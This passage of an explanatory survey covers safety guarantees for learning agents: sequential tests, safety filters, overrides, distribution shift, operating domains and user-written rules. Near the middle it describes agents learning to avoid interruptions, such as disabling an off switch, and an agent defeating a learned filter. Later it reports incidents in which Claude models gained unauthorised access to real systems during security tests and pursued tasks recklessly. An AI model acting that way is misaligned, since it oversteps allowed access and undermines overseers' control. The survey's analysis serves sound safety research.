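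An even split requires the supplier to know the number of updates in advance. If the number isn't fixed, the supplier can give update *k* an error probability of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares add up to no more than 5%, however many updates there are. The first update needs 72 clean runs, the 20th needs 177 and the 1,000th needs 328.

A tester may also want to check results as they come in and stop once they are good enough. Repeating an ordinary test after every run gives a policy just over the limit many chances to pass, so it will pass much more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking. One version keeps a score that starts at 1. For a violation rate limit of 5%, each clean run multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The policy passes when the score reaches 20.

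These multipliers average exactly 1 if the true violation rate is 5%, and less if the rate is higher. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that such a score then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it. But a policy needs 73 clean runs to pass instead of 59, and about 39 more for each violation. The score must restart at 1 for each updated policy. With 20 updates and a total δ of 5%, each policy's score must reach 400 rather than 20, which takes 146 clean runs.

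Sequential tests do not solve the problem of reused data. If a hospital retrains its tumour classifier 20 times, tests every version on the same held-out tumours, and lets the results influence later versions, those versions are partly fitted to the test tumours. Prinster and colleagues point out that earlier conformal guarantees held for any fixed policy, but no longer applied once somebody used them to select a policy.

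The hospital can limit the damage by telling the developers only whether each version passed or failed. There is then one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, which comes to about a million over 20 versions. The usual correction for testing many candidates can cover all of them. With a limit of 0.1% on missed tumours, a version passes if it misses none of about 17,000 held-out malignant tumours, and the same tumours can be used to test every version. Using fresh data each time would take about 6,000 tumours per version, or 120,000 in all. If the developers also see which tumours a version missed, the number of possible versions becomes so large that the correction is useless.

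### What a filter does to learning

A filter changes what the agent experiences, so it can change what the agent learns. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not make the agent worse at its task. To the learning algorithm, the filter and the environment together are just another environment, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges behind a filter. If the filter blocks only the actions it must block to enforce the rule, the best policy behind it earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule.

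To keep the can robot's battery from running flat, a filter has to block searches when the battery is low. The agent can still learn to recharge instead and earn about 1.33 points per period, the most any policy can earn without running the battery flat. A stricter filter that blocked every search would cut the reward to 1 point, and the theorem does not cover such a filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter predicted whether the car could still stop safely, and with it the car had no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Agents trained with either filter ended with at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. But all the filtered agents used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment is weak evidence that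 the filters would work with any algorithm.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) makes a more demanding comparison, with the best policy under no restrictions. A supervisor program follows the agent's sequence of actions and blocks any action that would break a rule. Chen proves that the agent can still learn the correct value of every action if and only if the rule leaves some permitted way to try every action in every state.

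Chen's examples use a grid of 16 squares, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. Under a rule against moving right twice in a row, the agent can still try moving right from every square. If it has just moved right into a square, it can leave, come back from below and then move right. Another rule lets the agent move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there, and the condition fails.

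This condition is stricter than many users need. Under the second rule, the agent can still reach the goal in six moves by alternating down and right, and no route is shorter. The condition also fails for any filter that always blocks some action in some state, as the can robot's filter does. It therefore suits rules about the order of actions better than rules about danger. Even when the condition holds, the agent learns the values for the unrestricted task, so it may break the rule once somebody removes the supervisor. A user can enforce a rule without knowing the environment, but checking Chen's condition requires a complete model of an environment without randomness.

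Oh and colleagues also require the user to keep the filter that the agent trained with. Near the edge of the platform, a robot that proposes speeding up earns the same reward as one that proposes braking, because the filter makes both brake. Training can produce either robot, and the one that proposes speeding up will fall if the user switches the filter off.

Adding a filter only after training is safe but can reduce performance. Suppose a route along the edge takes 10 steps and one through the middle takes 15, but the filter slows the robot so often that the edge route takes 30. A policy trained without the filter still chooses the edge, while one trained with it can learn to choose the middle. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the policy with the filter active. In one task, where a simulated humanoid robot had to walk while keeping clear of a protected area,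 the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter.

Zhang and colleagues' filter is a neural network that learns alongside the policy from data the policy helps produce. They acknowledge that the theory for perfect filters does not guarantee the safety of this one. A user of such a system can't treat safety as independent of the learning algorithm, because the filter's accuracy depends on what the agent did during training.

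### Which action gets the credit?

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to record something. Suppose the platform robot proposes speeding up, the filter makes it brake, and it earns 2 points. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four possible records, shown here with a penalty of 1 point:

| Method | What the algorithm records |
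|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | Speeding up earned 2 points |
| Credit the proposal, with a penalty | Speeding up earned 1 point |
| Credit the replacement | Braking earned 2 points |
| Record both | Speeding up earned 1 point, and braking earned 2 |

These methods were tested with five learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor, with ten training runs for each algorithm. On average, crediting the proposed action and applying a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the replacement helped when the filter substituted the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random safe one. The harm was clearest with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. The best way to record a replaced action therefore depends on both the filter and the algorithm.

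*Action aliasing* is one reason to use a penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses the term for cases in which a filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. If the highest safe speed is 1.6 metres per second, proposals of 1.7 and 10 both become 1.6 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that 1.7 was closer to being safe. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would show this. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty, which only separates safe proposals from unsafe ones.

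The filter keeps the agent safe whatever the size of this penalty, whereas a penalty for accidents has to be the right size to do so. The penalty also need not change the best behaviour. If the filter always makes the same replacement in the same situation, the agent can propose that replacement itself and avoid the penalty. But an agent that tries random variations near the limit will often incur the penalty, so a heavy one may keep the agent further from the limit than necessary.

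In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues found little theory about how filters affect convergence. A later proof by Oh and colleagues addresses part of this question, for perfect filters and algorithms that attribute the outcome to the action the agent proposed. It does not show how long learning takes. In their experiment, one filter sped up learning considerably in a task where driving fast often led to hitting the wall, and made less difference in a task with fewer dangers.

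### When a person overrides the agent

A supervisor can also override an agent, but is usually not there at every step. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and when it does, somebody shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, an algorithm that treats the shutdowns as part of the environment values the outdoor job at 0.5 points and learns to stay indoors. An algorithm that ignores the shutdowns values the job at 1 point and keeps sending the robot out.

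Interruptions don't change a fixed policy. Orseau and Armstrong study agents that keep learning, because these may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the off switch.

A small difference between learning algorithms can determine whether interruptions change what an agent learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each situation as if the agent will take the best action next. Sarsa, a similar one, uses the action that actually comes next, even if a supervisor imposed it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns in the long run, but do affect what Sarsa learns unless the designer makes a small change to it. The proof requires the agent to go uninterrupted often enough to keep trying every action, so it doesn't cover a filter that always blocks an action.

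*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to other kinds of override. It shows that an agent's response depends on the exact objective its algorithm optimises and on which action the algorithm records. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward adapt to overrides. Q-learning ignores an override if it records the imposed action, but can adapt if it records the agent's own proposal, because the override then becomes part of how the environment behaves. A user therefore cannot predict how the agent will respond from the algorithm's name alone.

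Which response is better depends on the override. A user normally wants the agent to adapt to a permanent filter, so that it stops choosing routes where the filter keeps blocking it, but to carry on after an emergency stop as if nobody will press the button again. Adapting is risky if the filter has weaknesses. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee only by assuming that the filter is never wrong.

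### What to ask a supplier

A user does not have to understand the learning algorithm, but should ask the supplier whether the policy can change after delivery. If the policy is fixed, the user can rely on a valid test of the delivered version. If it can change, the user needs to know whether every new version passes a check before use, what the total error probability is over all planned updates, and whether the supplier reuses test data.

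If the product has a filter, the user should ask whether the agent trained with that filter, what happens when the filter is off, and whether the filter keeps learning. If the agent learns in use, the supplier should be able to say which action the algorithm records after an override, and whether the agent adapts to overrides or ignores them.

The supplier can check that last answer by experiment. For the warehouse robot, the supplier could train two copies, one with frequent shutdowns outside and one without, and then compare how often each goes outside when nobody interrupts it.

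## Does a guarantee hold when the environment changes?

An insulin calculator that never changes can still become unsafe, because the patient's health can change or a new patient can start using it. A safety test applies to later use only if the conditions stay the same or somebody can show that the differences don't affect safety.

For a statistical test, conditions are the same only if the test runs and the runs in use come from the same probability distribution. Each kind of situation must come up as often in use as in testing, and the same action in the same situation must have the same chance of each result. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* that Seldonian guarantees assume this. A guarantee that *g* is probably at most zero in the old conditions implies nothing about *g* in the new ones.

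### A valid bound that fails in winter

Suppose a delivery robot breaks a safety rule in 2% of runs on dry floors and 20% of runs on wet ones. The user accepts violations in at most 5% of runs. A tester records 1,000 runs in summer, when one floor in ten is wet. In winter, half the floors are wet.

| | Violations on dry floors | Violations on wet floors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer test | 18 in 900 runs | 20 in 100 runs | 3.8% |
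| Winter use | 10 in 500 runs | 100 in 500 runs | 11% |

The summer result narrowly passes the exact test with an error probability, δ, of 5%, and the robot does meet the limit in summer. In winter its violation rate is more than twice the limit, although neither the policy nor the risk on each kind of floor has changed. The rate exceeds the 5% limit when more than one floor in six is wet. δ does not cover this failure because it only allows for an unlucky sample of summer runs. Testing on more summer runs would not make the result any more reliable for winter.

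The risk can also change while the mix of floors stays the same. If worn tyres double the violation rate on wet floors to 40%, the overall rate in summer rises to 5.8%. A user who monitored only the share of wet floors would miss this increase.

### From one patient to nine others

The Seldonian insulin experiment tested new settings on the same simulated patient who had supplied the data. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) instead tested policies on patients not used in training. The policies came from eight constrained learning algorithms, several based on Lagrangian training. The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, in children, adolescents and adults.

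For each of the 72 combinations, the agent learned from a single simulated patient. It could recommend a meal or an extra dose of insulin every five minutes, and it trained for five million of these steps, or about 47 years of simulated time. The researchers then tested the policy on nine other patients from the same age group. The patients differed in how they absorbed food and responded to insulin, and the agent could not observe these traits directly.

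The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Seven of the eight algorithms achieved 83% to 89% on the training patients but only 74% to 78% on new ones, a drop of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. A ten-point drop means 2.4 more hours outside the healthy range each day. The researchers' targets were over 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, achieved only 37% on the training patients, so its two-point gain on new ones is little evidence of how well it generalises.

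The size of the loss is a little uncertain. The study's separate results for each diabetes type imply somewhat better scores on new patients for most algorithms, which would put the losses at roughly 6 to 13 points.

The tests used new patients and also ran longer than training. Each training episode lasted one day and each test lasted seven, so small errors had more time to build up. But Kwon and colleagues also report the training patients' scores over seven days, so the longer runs affect both groups, and most of the gap between them seems to come from the new patients. A one-day test on new patients would show whether the longer runs add to the gap, since errors might build up faster in an unfamiliar patient than in a familiar one.

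Learning from only one patient is an extreme case, which the researchers chose in order to imitate scarce medical data. More varied training would probably narrow the gap, but the user still would not know whether the next patient resembled those in the training data.

### What a predictive filter added

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter without retraining the policies. A neural network, adjusted to each patient's recent readings, predicts blood sugar for the next two hours under each of the agent's most likely recommendations. The filter makes a recommendation less likely if predicted blood sugar rises too high or falls below 80 mg/dL, ten above the clinical limit of 70. If blood sugar is already below 60, the filter recommends food and no insulin.

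For comparison, the researchers tried fixed rules modelled on those in commercial pumps. These rules suspend insulin when blood sugar is below 100 and falling, for example, and require a correction when it is above 250 and little insulin is active. The table gives the time in range on new patients for PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of PPO:

| Diabetes type | No filter | Fixed rules | Predictive filter |
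|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 79% | 73% | 86% |
| Type 2 with pump | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| Type 2 without pump | 78% | 77% | 82% |

The predictive filter's largest gains, up to 14 points, occurred only in type 2 patients with pumps, and several algorithms gained less than 5 points in that group. In type 1 patients, the effect ranged from almost nothing to 8 points.

The fixed rules reduced time in range in 18 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, and raised the overall risk index in 23. Blocking insulin prevented low blood sugar but often let blood sugar climb too high. A forced correction could then lower it too far, making the patient need food again. Still, the fixed rules left fewer episodes of low blood sugar than the predictive filter in 21 of the 24 combinations, so a user whose only constraint is on low blood sugar might reasonably prefer them.

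The predictive filter comes with a theorem. If the probability that the network overestimates blood sugar by more than ε at any point in the next two hours is at most α, and the filter's threshold is 70 + ε, then an action the filter permits keeps blood sugar at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. Here ε is 10 mg/dL. The average error was 2.8 in the main accuracy test, well below that margin, but for unseen patients it ranged from about 8 in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 in children with type 1. Some of those errors are harmless underestimates, but the theorem depends on the largest overestimate in two hours, which is harder to limit than the average error. Without a measured value of α for new patients, the theorem's minimum probability of safety can't be calculated for them.

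The software also departs from the theorem in two ways. It makes flagged actions less likely but does not rule them out, and it stops using predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, because small errors there led to needless corrections. The theorem therefore does not cover a patient whose reading is 75. The filter clearly helped in simulation, but its guarantee holds only if someone knows how wrong the predictions can be for a patient nobody has studied.

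### Allowing for a known change

The delivery robot's tester could have predicted the winter failure by reweighting the summer data. If half the floors will be wet instead of a tenth, each wet run gets a weight of 5 and each dry run a weight of 5/9. The 38 recorded violations then become 110 per 1,000 runs, which is the correct winter rate.

Giguere and colleagues build this reweighting into a Seldonian safety test. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range for each, and the algorithm tests the worst mix in the range. If the user expects 5% to 30% of floors to be wet, the violation rate at 30% is about 7.4%, so the algorithm should return No Solution Found.

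The researchers tested their method on US census records and the Brazilian student records. When the mix of people changed, models from earlier methods, including Seldonian ones, sometimes broke the fairness limits, but models from the new method did not. With enough data, the new method lost no accuracy and rarely returned No Solution Found. The researchers created each change by resampling the records to fit their assumptions exactly, so the experiment shows that the method works under those assumptions, but not how often real changes satisfy them.

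Reweighting mainly assumes that behaviour within each group stays the same, so the robot's user can allow for more wet floors but not for worn tyres. The data must also record which group each case belongs to and contain enough cases from every group. Reweighting could not have closed the gap in the diabetes study, because one patient's data cannot show how a different patient responds to insulin, however it is weighted.

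A user who cannot predict the group proportions may still be able to limit them to a range. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, derive fairness guarantees that hold across a range of group proportions, without requiring knowledge of the actual proportions in use.

For continuous measurements, the user can limit how far conditions move. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound whose basic form is

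risk in use ≤ risk in testing + *L* × ρ

where ρ (rho) limits how far the inputs move on average, and *L* limits how much the risk can change per unit of movement. Suppose the robot's violation rate changes by at most 0.4 percentage points for each kilogram of cargo, and loads shift by at most 3 kilograms on average. A rate of 3.8% can then rise to at most 5%. The designer can obtain *L* by analysing the policy, but somebody has to choose ρ or estimate it from data. The bound again requires the same input to have the same chance of each outcome. Inputs alone cannot confirm this, so the user needs some results from the new conditions.

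The agent itself can change the environment. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) gives the example of loan applicants who alter their applications, or stop applying, in response to a lender's algorithm. A user who wants to set a bound in advance must then predict how people will react to the policy.

### Fresh data and monitoring

If nobody can describe the change in advance, the tester can collect new data under the conditions of use. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) does this for power grids, where a controller's actions change the conditions it will face. It calibrates on a fresh sample from actual use because reweighting old records would require knowing how much more or less likely each record is under the new conditions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*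 (2025) similarly tests the policy and its filter together on runs that start from situations typical of deployment. The user no longer has to describe what changed, but somebody has to run an agent without a guarantee until there is enough data.

New data can also show that the agent should do less. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident. In one test, 30% of requests were outside the system's subject, far more than when its designers certified it, and the accuracy of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised accuracy to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. A change in the correct answers was worse. At a severity of 5%, new labelled data restored accuracy to 91% only by roughly halving the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered nothing.

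Monitoring can reveal that such a repair is needed, but often slowly. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% change in the correct answers. Suppose the delivery robot's violation rate rises from 5% to 6%, and its user will accept at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 1,000 runs, with about 60 violations, the monitor has only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise.

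### Conditions that drift

Many changes are gradual, such as a battery losing capacity. Suppose a robot's monthly violation rate rises steadily from 2.0% to 4.0% over six months. The average is 3%, which is below a 5% limit, but if the trend continues, the rate will reach 5.2% in month nine.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian safety test to such trends. Its algorithm reweights each past run to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed at that time. It then fits a curve to these estimates to forecast the candidate's future performance, with a margin for error. It does the same for the existing policy, because a policy that was safe in the past may not stay safe. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if its pessimistic forecast is better than the existing policy's optimistic one. Otherwise,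 the user keeps the existing policy, which may be getting worse.

Chandak and colleagues explain that no method can give a useful guarantee if the environment can change arbitrarily, because past data then can't be used to predict the future. Limiting how fast the transition probabilities change is not enough in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a total change of only 0.001 in the probabilities for each action can move a policy's expected total reward by almost 10 points per episode, on a scale from −100 to 100. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known general form. Their method does not cover sudden changes, such as physical damage to a robot, or changes caused by the agent's own actions.

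An agent could instead keep learning as conditions change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this with simulated robots, including one that lost and regained a leg every million steps. Existing methods generally could not both obey the safety limits and remember how to act when earlier conditions returned. The researchers told the agents when each change happened and applied the limits only on average, so the task would probably be harder outside a laboratory.

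Even an agent that can adapt may adapt too late. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a future situation as unsafe if conditions will change faster than the agent can adjust. In a simulated driving task, this reduced violations mainly in short periods around each change. The method needs a forecast of the change and a measurement of how quickly the agent learns.

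### Declaring where the agent may be used

A user who cannot extend a guarantee to new conditions can restrict the agent to those the guarantee already covers. A declared operating domain lists the conditions in which the evidence applies, and nobody may use the agent outside them. The delivery robot's domain might be "dry indoor floors, loads up to 20 kilograms".

A guarantee for software can depend on many conditions staying the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that grade other models' answers. Each certificate applies to one answering model with fixed settings, one set of standing instructions and one distribution of prompts. The distribution may include hostile prompts, but changing the model, its settings, the instructions or the distribution requires a new calculation on labelled examples.

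An agent should be tested under a wider range of conditions than it will be permitted to work in. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets a 5% violation limit for robot policies that work from images and instructions. The typical violation rate stayed within the limit under several changes, including a different set of objects. It rose to 5.4% when one parameter was just outside the calibrated range, and to 11.2% when the parameter was further outside. The paper recommends calibrating with values of that parameter up to 0.20 if the robot will work only with values up to 0.15.

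An operating domain also needs a boundary that somebody can check and a safe action for when the agent crosses it. A robot with a moisture sensor can detect a wet floor and stop. An insulin pump cannot directly measure the traits that made the patients in Kwon and colleagues' study differ, so "patients who respond to insulin like those in the test" is not a usable boundary. A doctor could restrict the agent by age and weight, but the study already grouped patients by age, and its policies still failed on new patients.

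### When the people in charge are wrong

Declaring a domain does not help if the people responsible are mistaken about where the agent is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected. According to the company, the cause was a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, and neither organisation knew about the connection. Anthropic had left out the safeguards that it adds to its released products, an omission it says is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

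The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, Anthropic published its own assessment, which revised that explanation and added a fourth incident, from January, that the company had found only in August. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An accurate description of the environment might have prevented the harm, but the wrong description does not fully explain the models' behaviour.

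Anthropic also rebuilt one of the scenarios as a genuine simulation and found that newer models took harmful actions less often. It is cautious about applying this result to the real world because the new test was a simulation. The company says that building tests that show how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem.

The missing fact in these incidents was whether the computer had a route to the internet, which is much easier to establish than how a patient responds to insulin. An engineer can test this before the agent starts, and Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

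## Can users say correctly what the agent must not do?

Every safety test, filter and proof compares an agent's behaviour with somebody's statement of what the agent must not do. Thomas and colleagues argue that ordinary users can supply this statement, because they only have to recognise bad behaviour in a history.

### Recognising bad behaviour in a record

It is reasonable to ask a doctor to mark many harms, such as low blood sugar. But the doctor can only mark harms that appear in the record and that the doctor thinks to look for.

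A rare harm may not appear in the record. Suppose an insulin calculator's settings put the patient in a coma on one day in 1,000. A year of records then has a 69% chance of containing no such day. If it contains none, the doctor can still define the event, but every day scores zero, so the t-test in the insulin algorithm would pass all 27 alternatives, however dangerous they were. A strict test based on Hoeffding's inequality would reject them all. The doctor can avoid both outcomes by scoring something more common that leads to the harm, such as time spent with low blood sugar, but must know what leads to it.

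Other harms appear after the record ends. Each history in the insulin study covers one day, but Thomas and colleagues mention that repeated moderate episodes of low blood sugar can make a patient less able to notice a later, severe one. A user who scores days separately can't see this effect in any single day, so they have to know about it already and count moderate episodes as harmful.

The record may also leave out the harm itself. An insulin pump's log shows low blood sugar at four o'clock, but not that the patient was driving at the time and hit another car.

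Nobody can score a harm they haven't thought of, although a cap relative to a reference policy does limit such harms.

### Limiting only one kind of harm

The main insulin experiment constrained only low blood sugar, and high blood sugar often increased. Thomas and colleagues expected this because, for this patient and these ranges, any change that reduced one increased the other. The objective penalised low blood sugar more heavily, so a policy could score better overall while causing more high blood sugar.

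When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm always returned No Solution Found, because no option could both meet the constraint and improve on the physician's ranges. The program they ran presumably compared each option with the original ranges on the objective, although the pseudocode in their supplement has no such step. Eight of the ten simulated adults seem to have had the same conflict.

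A user who gets this answer can't tell whether the request was impossible or there was too little data. Thomas and colleagues leave the problem of explaining the reason to future work.

The conflict also depends on the starting point. When the algorithm started from a different, worse set of ranges, it reduced both low and high blood sugar, even though the constraint still covered only low blood sugar. To predict whether leaving out a constraint on high blood sugar would matter, the user would have to know how the patient responds to different settings, which is the knowledge the method was meant to make unnecessary.

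Users who recognise a bad day must also judge how bad it was. The researchers leave practitioners to decide whether severe episodes should count for more, and whether a slight increase in mild low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a large reduction in high blood sugar. Someone then has to express both amounts as numbers.

### Can people check a formal rule?

Many filters and verifiers need the user's rule in a formal language such as temporal logic. Researchers often describe these languages as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

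In one test, 62 adults, some of them recruited from research groups that work on formal methods, saw a map for a game of capture the flag. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red opponents, who never moved. Participants also saw a rule that limited the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some plans that followed it would lose, or no plan could follow it. For example, the rule "reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent" allows a losing plan, because the blue team could reach the flag and stay there.

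Participants each judged 30 rules and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the rules in the experiment were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan the rule allowed. Wrongly approving a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits the harm.

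People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the errors either. Participants saw some rules presented as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but were not significantly more accurate with it.

People who check rules for a living and know the system well might do better. But the rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, and a rule book for a real robot would be much longer.

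In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the first study. The teaching doesn't explain the difference, because people taught this way, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who got neither the teaching nor feedback.

People may be better at judging a single run than a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than people who judged rules. Some of the difference probably comes from their training in logic, and from having two possible answers instead of three. Still, the comparison somewhat supports the Seldonian approach of asking users about histories.

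### Learning a rule from labelled runs

If users can judge an agent's runs but not formulas, software can use their judgements to find the formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must deliver each object before picking up another. The user knows this rule but can't write it in temporal logic.

The software lists every formula up to a certain length that fits the runs the user has labelled so far. It then picks two of these formulas, finds a short run that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Suppose one formula only requires a delivery some time after each pickup, while the other also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The software shows the run "pick up, pick up, deliver". If the user rejects it, the software eliminates the looser formula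 and any others that allow the run.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. When the software compared all the remaining candidates, it always found the right rule. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels, or 2.5 in simulated environments where only some runs were possible.

The method is certain to succeed if the right rule is on the list, the search for distinguishing runs is complete and every label is correct. A user who isn't sure that the rule is on the list can test the learned formula by labeling fresh runs. If the formula agrees with 300 correct labels, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong about no more than 1% of runs from the same source.

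In the experiments, however, the labels came from a program that already had the right formula. A real user will make mistakes, and one wrong label permanently removes the right formula from the list. A user who mislabels one run in 20 has only a 44% chance of getting 16 labels all correct.

Someone also has to choose in advance which events the formulas can mention. If the list includes pickups and deliveries but not dropped objects, no number of labels will produce a rule against dropping things.

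### Learning limits from safe behaviour

A user may have examples of safe behaviour but no labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. In recorded car journeys, for example, the drivers had different destinations and preferences, but they all kept their distance from other cars.

Inverse reinforcement learning can use such examples to look for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can be unsafe when the demonstrators were obeying a limit. For example, if the can robot is limited to one rescue per 24 periods, its best policy on a low battery is a random mixture of searching and recharging. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal has to value the two equally, so an agent trained on that reward could search every time and run flat twice as often as the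 user allowed.

Lindner and colleagues instead learn the limits directly. Somebody first chooses the features that might matter for safety, such as close approaches and hard braking. Suppose one safe driver averages two close approaches and six hard brakes per trip, and another averages six and two. A policy that averages four of each will meet any limit on a weighted total of the two features that both drivers meet. The agent picks the policy that earns the most reward on its own task from those whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages.

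Every policy in this set is safe, meaning its average cost is within the limits. The demonstrators need not have been good at their tasks, as long as they were safe. But the set can be oddly restrictive. It excludes a policy that averages three close approaches and three hard brakes, because nobody has specified that fewer of each is better.

In practice, the software has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from recorded runs. According to the paper, the limits then hold to within a tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each demonstrator supplies more than

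*d* × ln(*nk* / δ) / (2ε² × (1 − γ))

runs, where *d* is the number of features, *n* the number of limits, *k* the number of demonstrators and γ the discount factor. With two features, one limit, ten demonstrators, γ of 0.9, ε of 0.1 and δ of 5%, this comes to about 5,300 runs each. That looks too low. With this discount factor, a run's total cost can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 26,500.

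In a driving simulation, the learned limits led to safe driving and worked for new tasks, while methods that infer a reward often produced unsafe policies.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) also infer rewards from an expert's behaviour, but they consider every reward under which the expert's policy scores within ε points of the best possible, assuming that the true reward is one of them. There are usually many such rewards, and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest score under any of them is highest.

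In one example, an expert takes the top route rather than the bottom one. The top route is worth 100 points under one possible reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε at 25, both rewards fit the expert's choice, since the expert gave up at most 20 points. The agent therefore takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 points, instead of copying the expert and risking 70.

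The agent is guaranteed to earn at least this worst-case score if the true reward is one of those that fit. This does not limit harm, and the score may be low if every policy does badly under some plausible reward. The method can work with a single expert, but the software needs that expert's average features and must be able to find the best policy for any reward. In practice, this requires a good simulator or a lot of experience in the environment. The user also has to choose ε. If it is too small, the true reward may be excluded, and if it is too large, the agent becomes needlessly cautious.

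The method can also help when the new environment contains a feature that was absent from the expert's, such as a patch of lava. The software treats the feature as possibly very bad, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. But this only works if the agent's description of the environment includes that feature.

An agent can also ask the user about side effects before acting. For example, a cleaning robot might have a list of ten things it could disturb, all forbidden until the user gives permission. If the robot always recognises these things, it will never disturb one without permission. It needs at most ten answers, and fewer if it only asks about things in its way. Whoever writes the list has to think of the side effects, so the user doesn't have to.

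### Plain-language rules for language-model agents

Users of language-model agents usually write their rules in ordinary English. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to book a flight. Several recent systems translate a user's rules into code that checks each call before it runs.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for company manuals. In its running example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking anything and may not book flights under 500 kilometres. It may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

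One language model translates the manual into formulas. A second reads the manual separately, writes example runs and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' verdicts with these labels and sends any disagreements back to the models. A third model resolves any that remain. The process stops when the verdicts match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues consider a match some evidence that the translation is right, but not proof. Both models might misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

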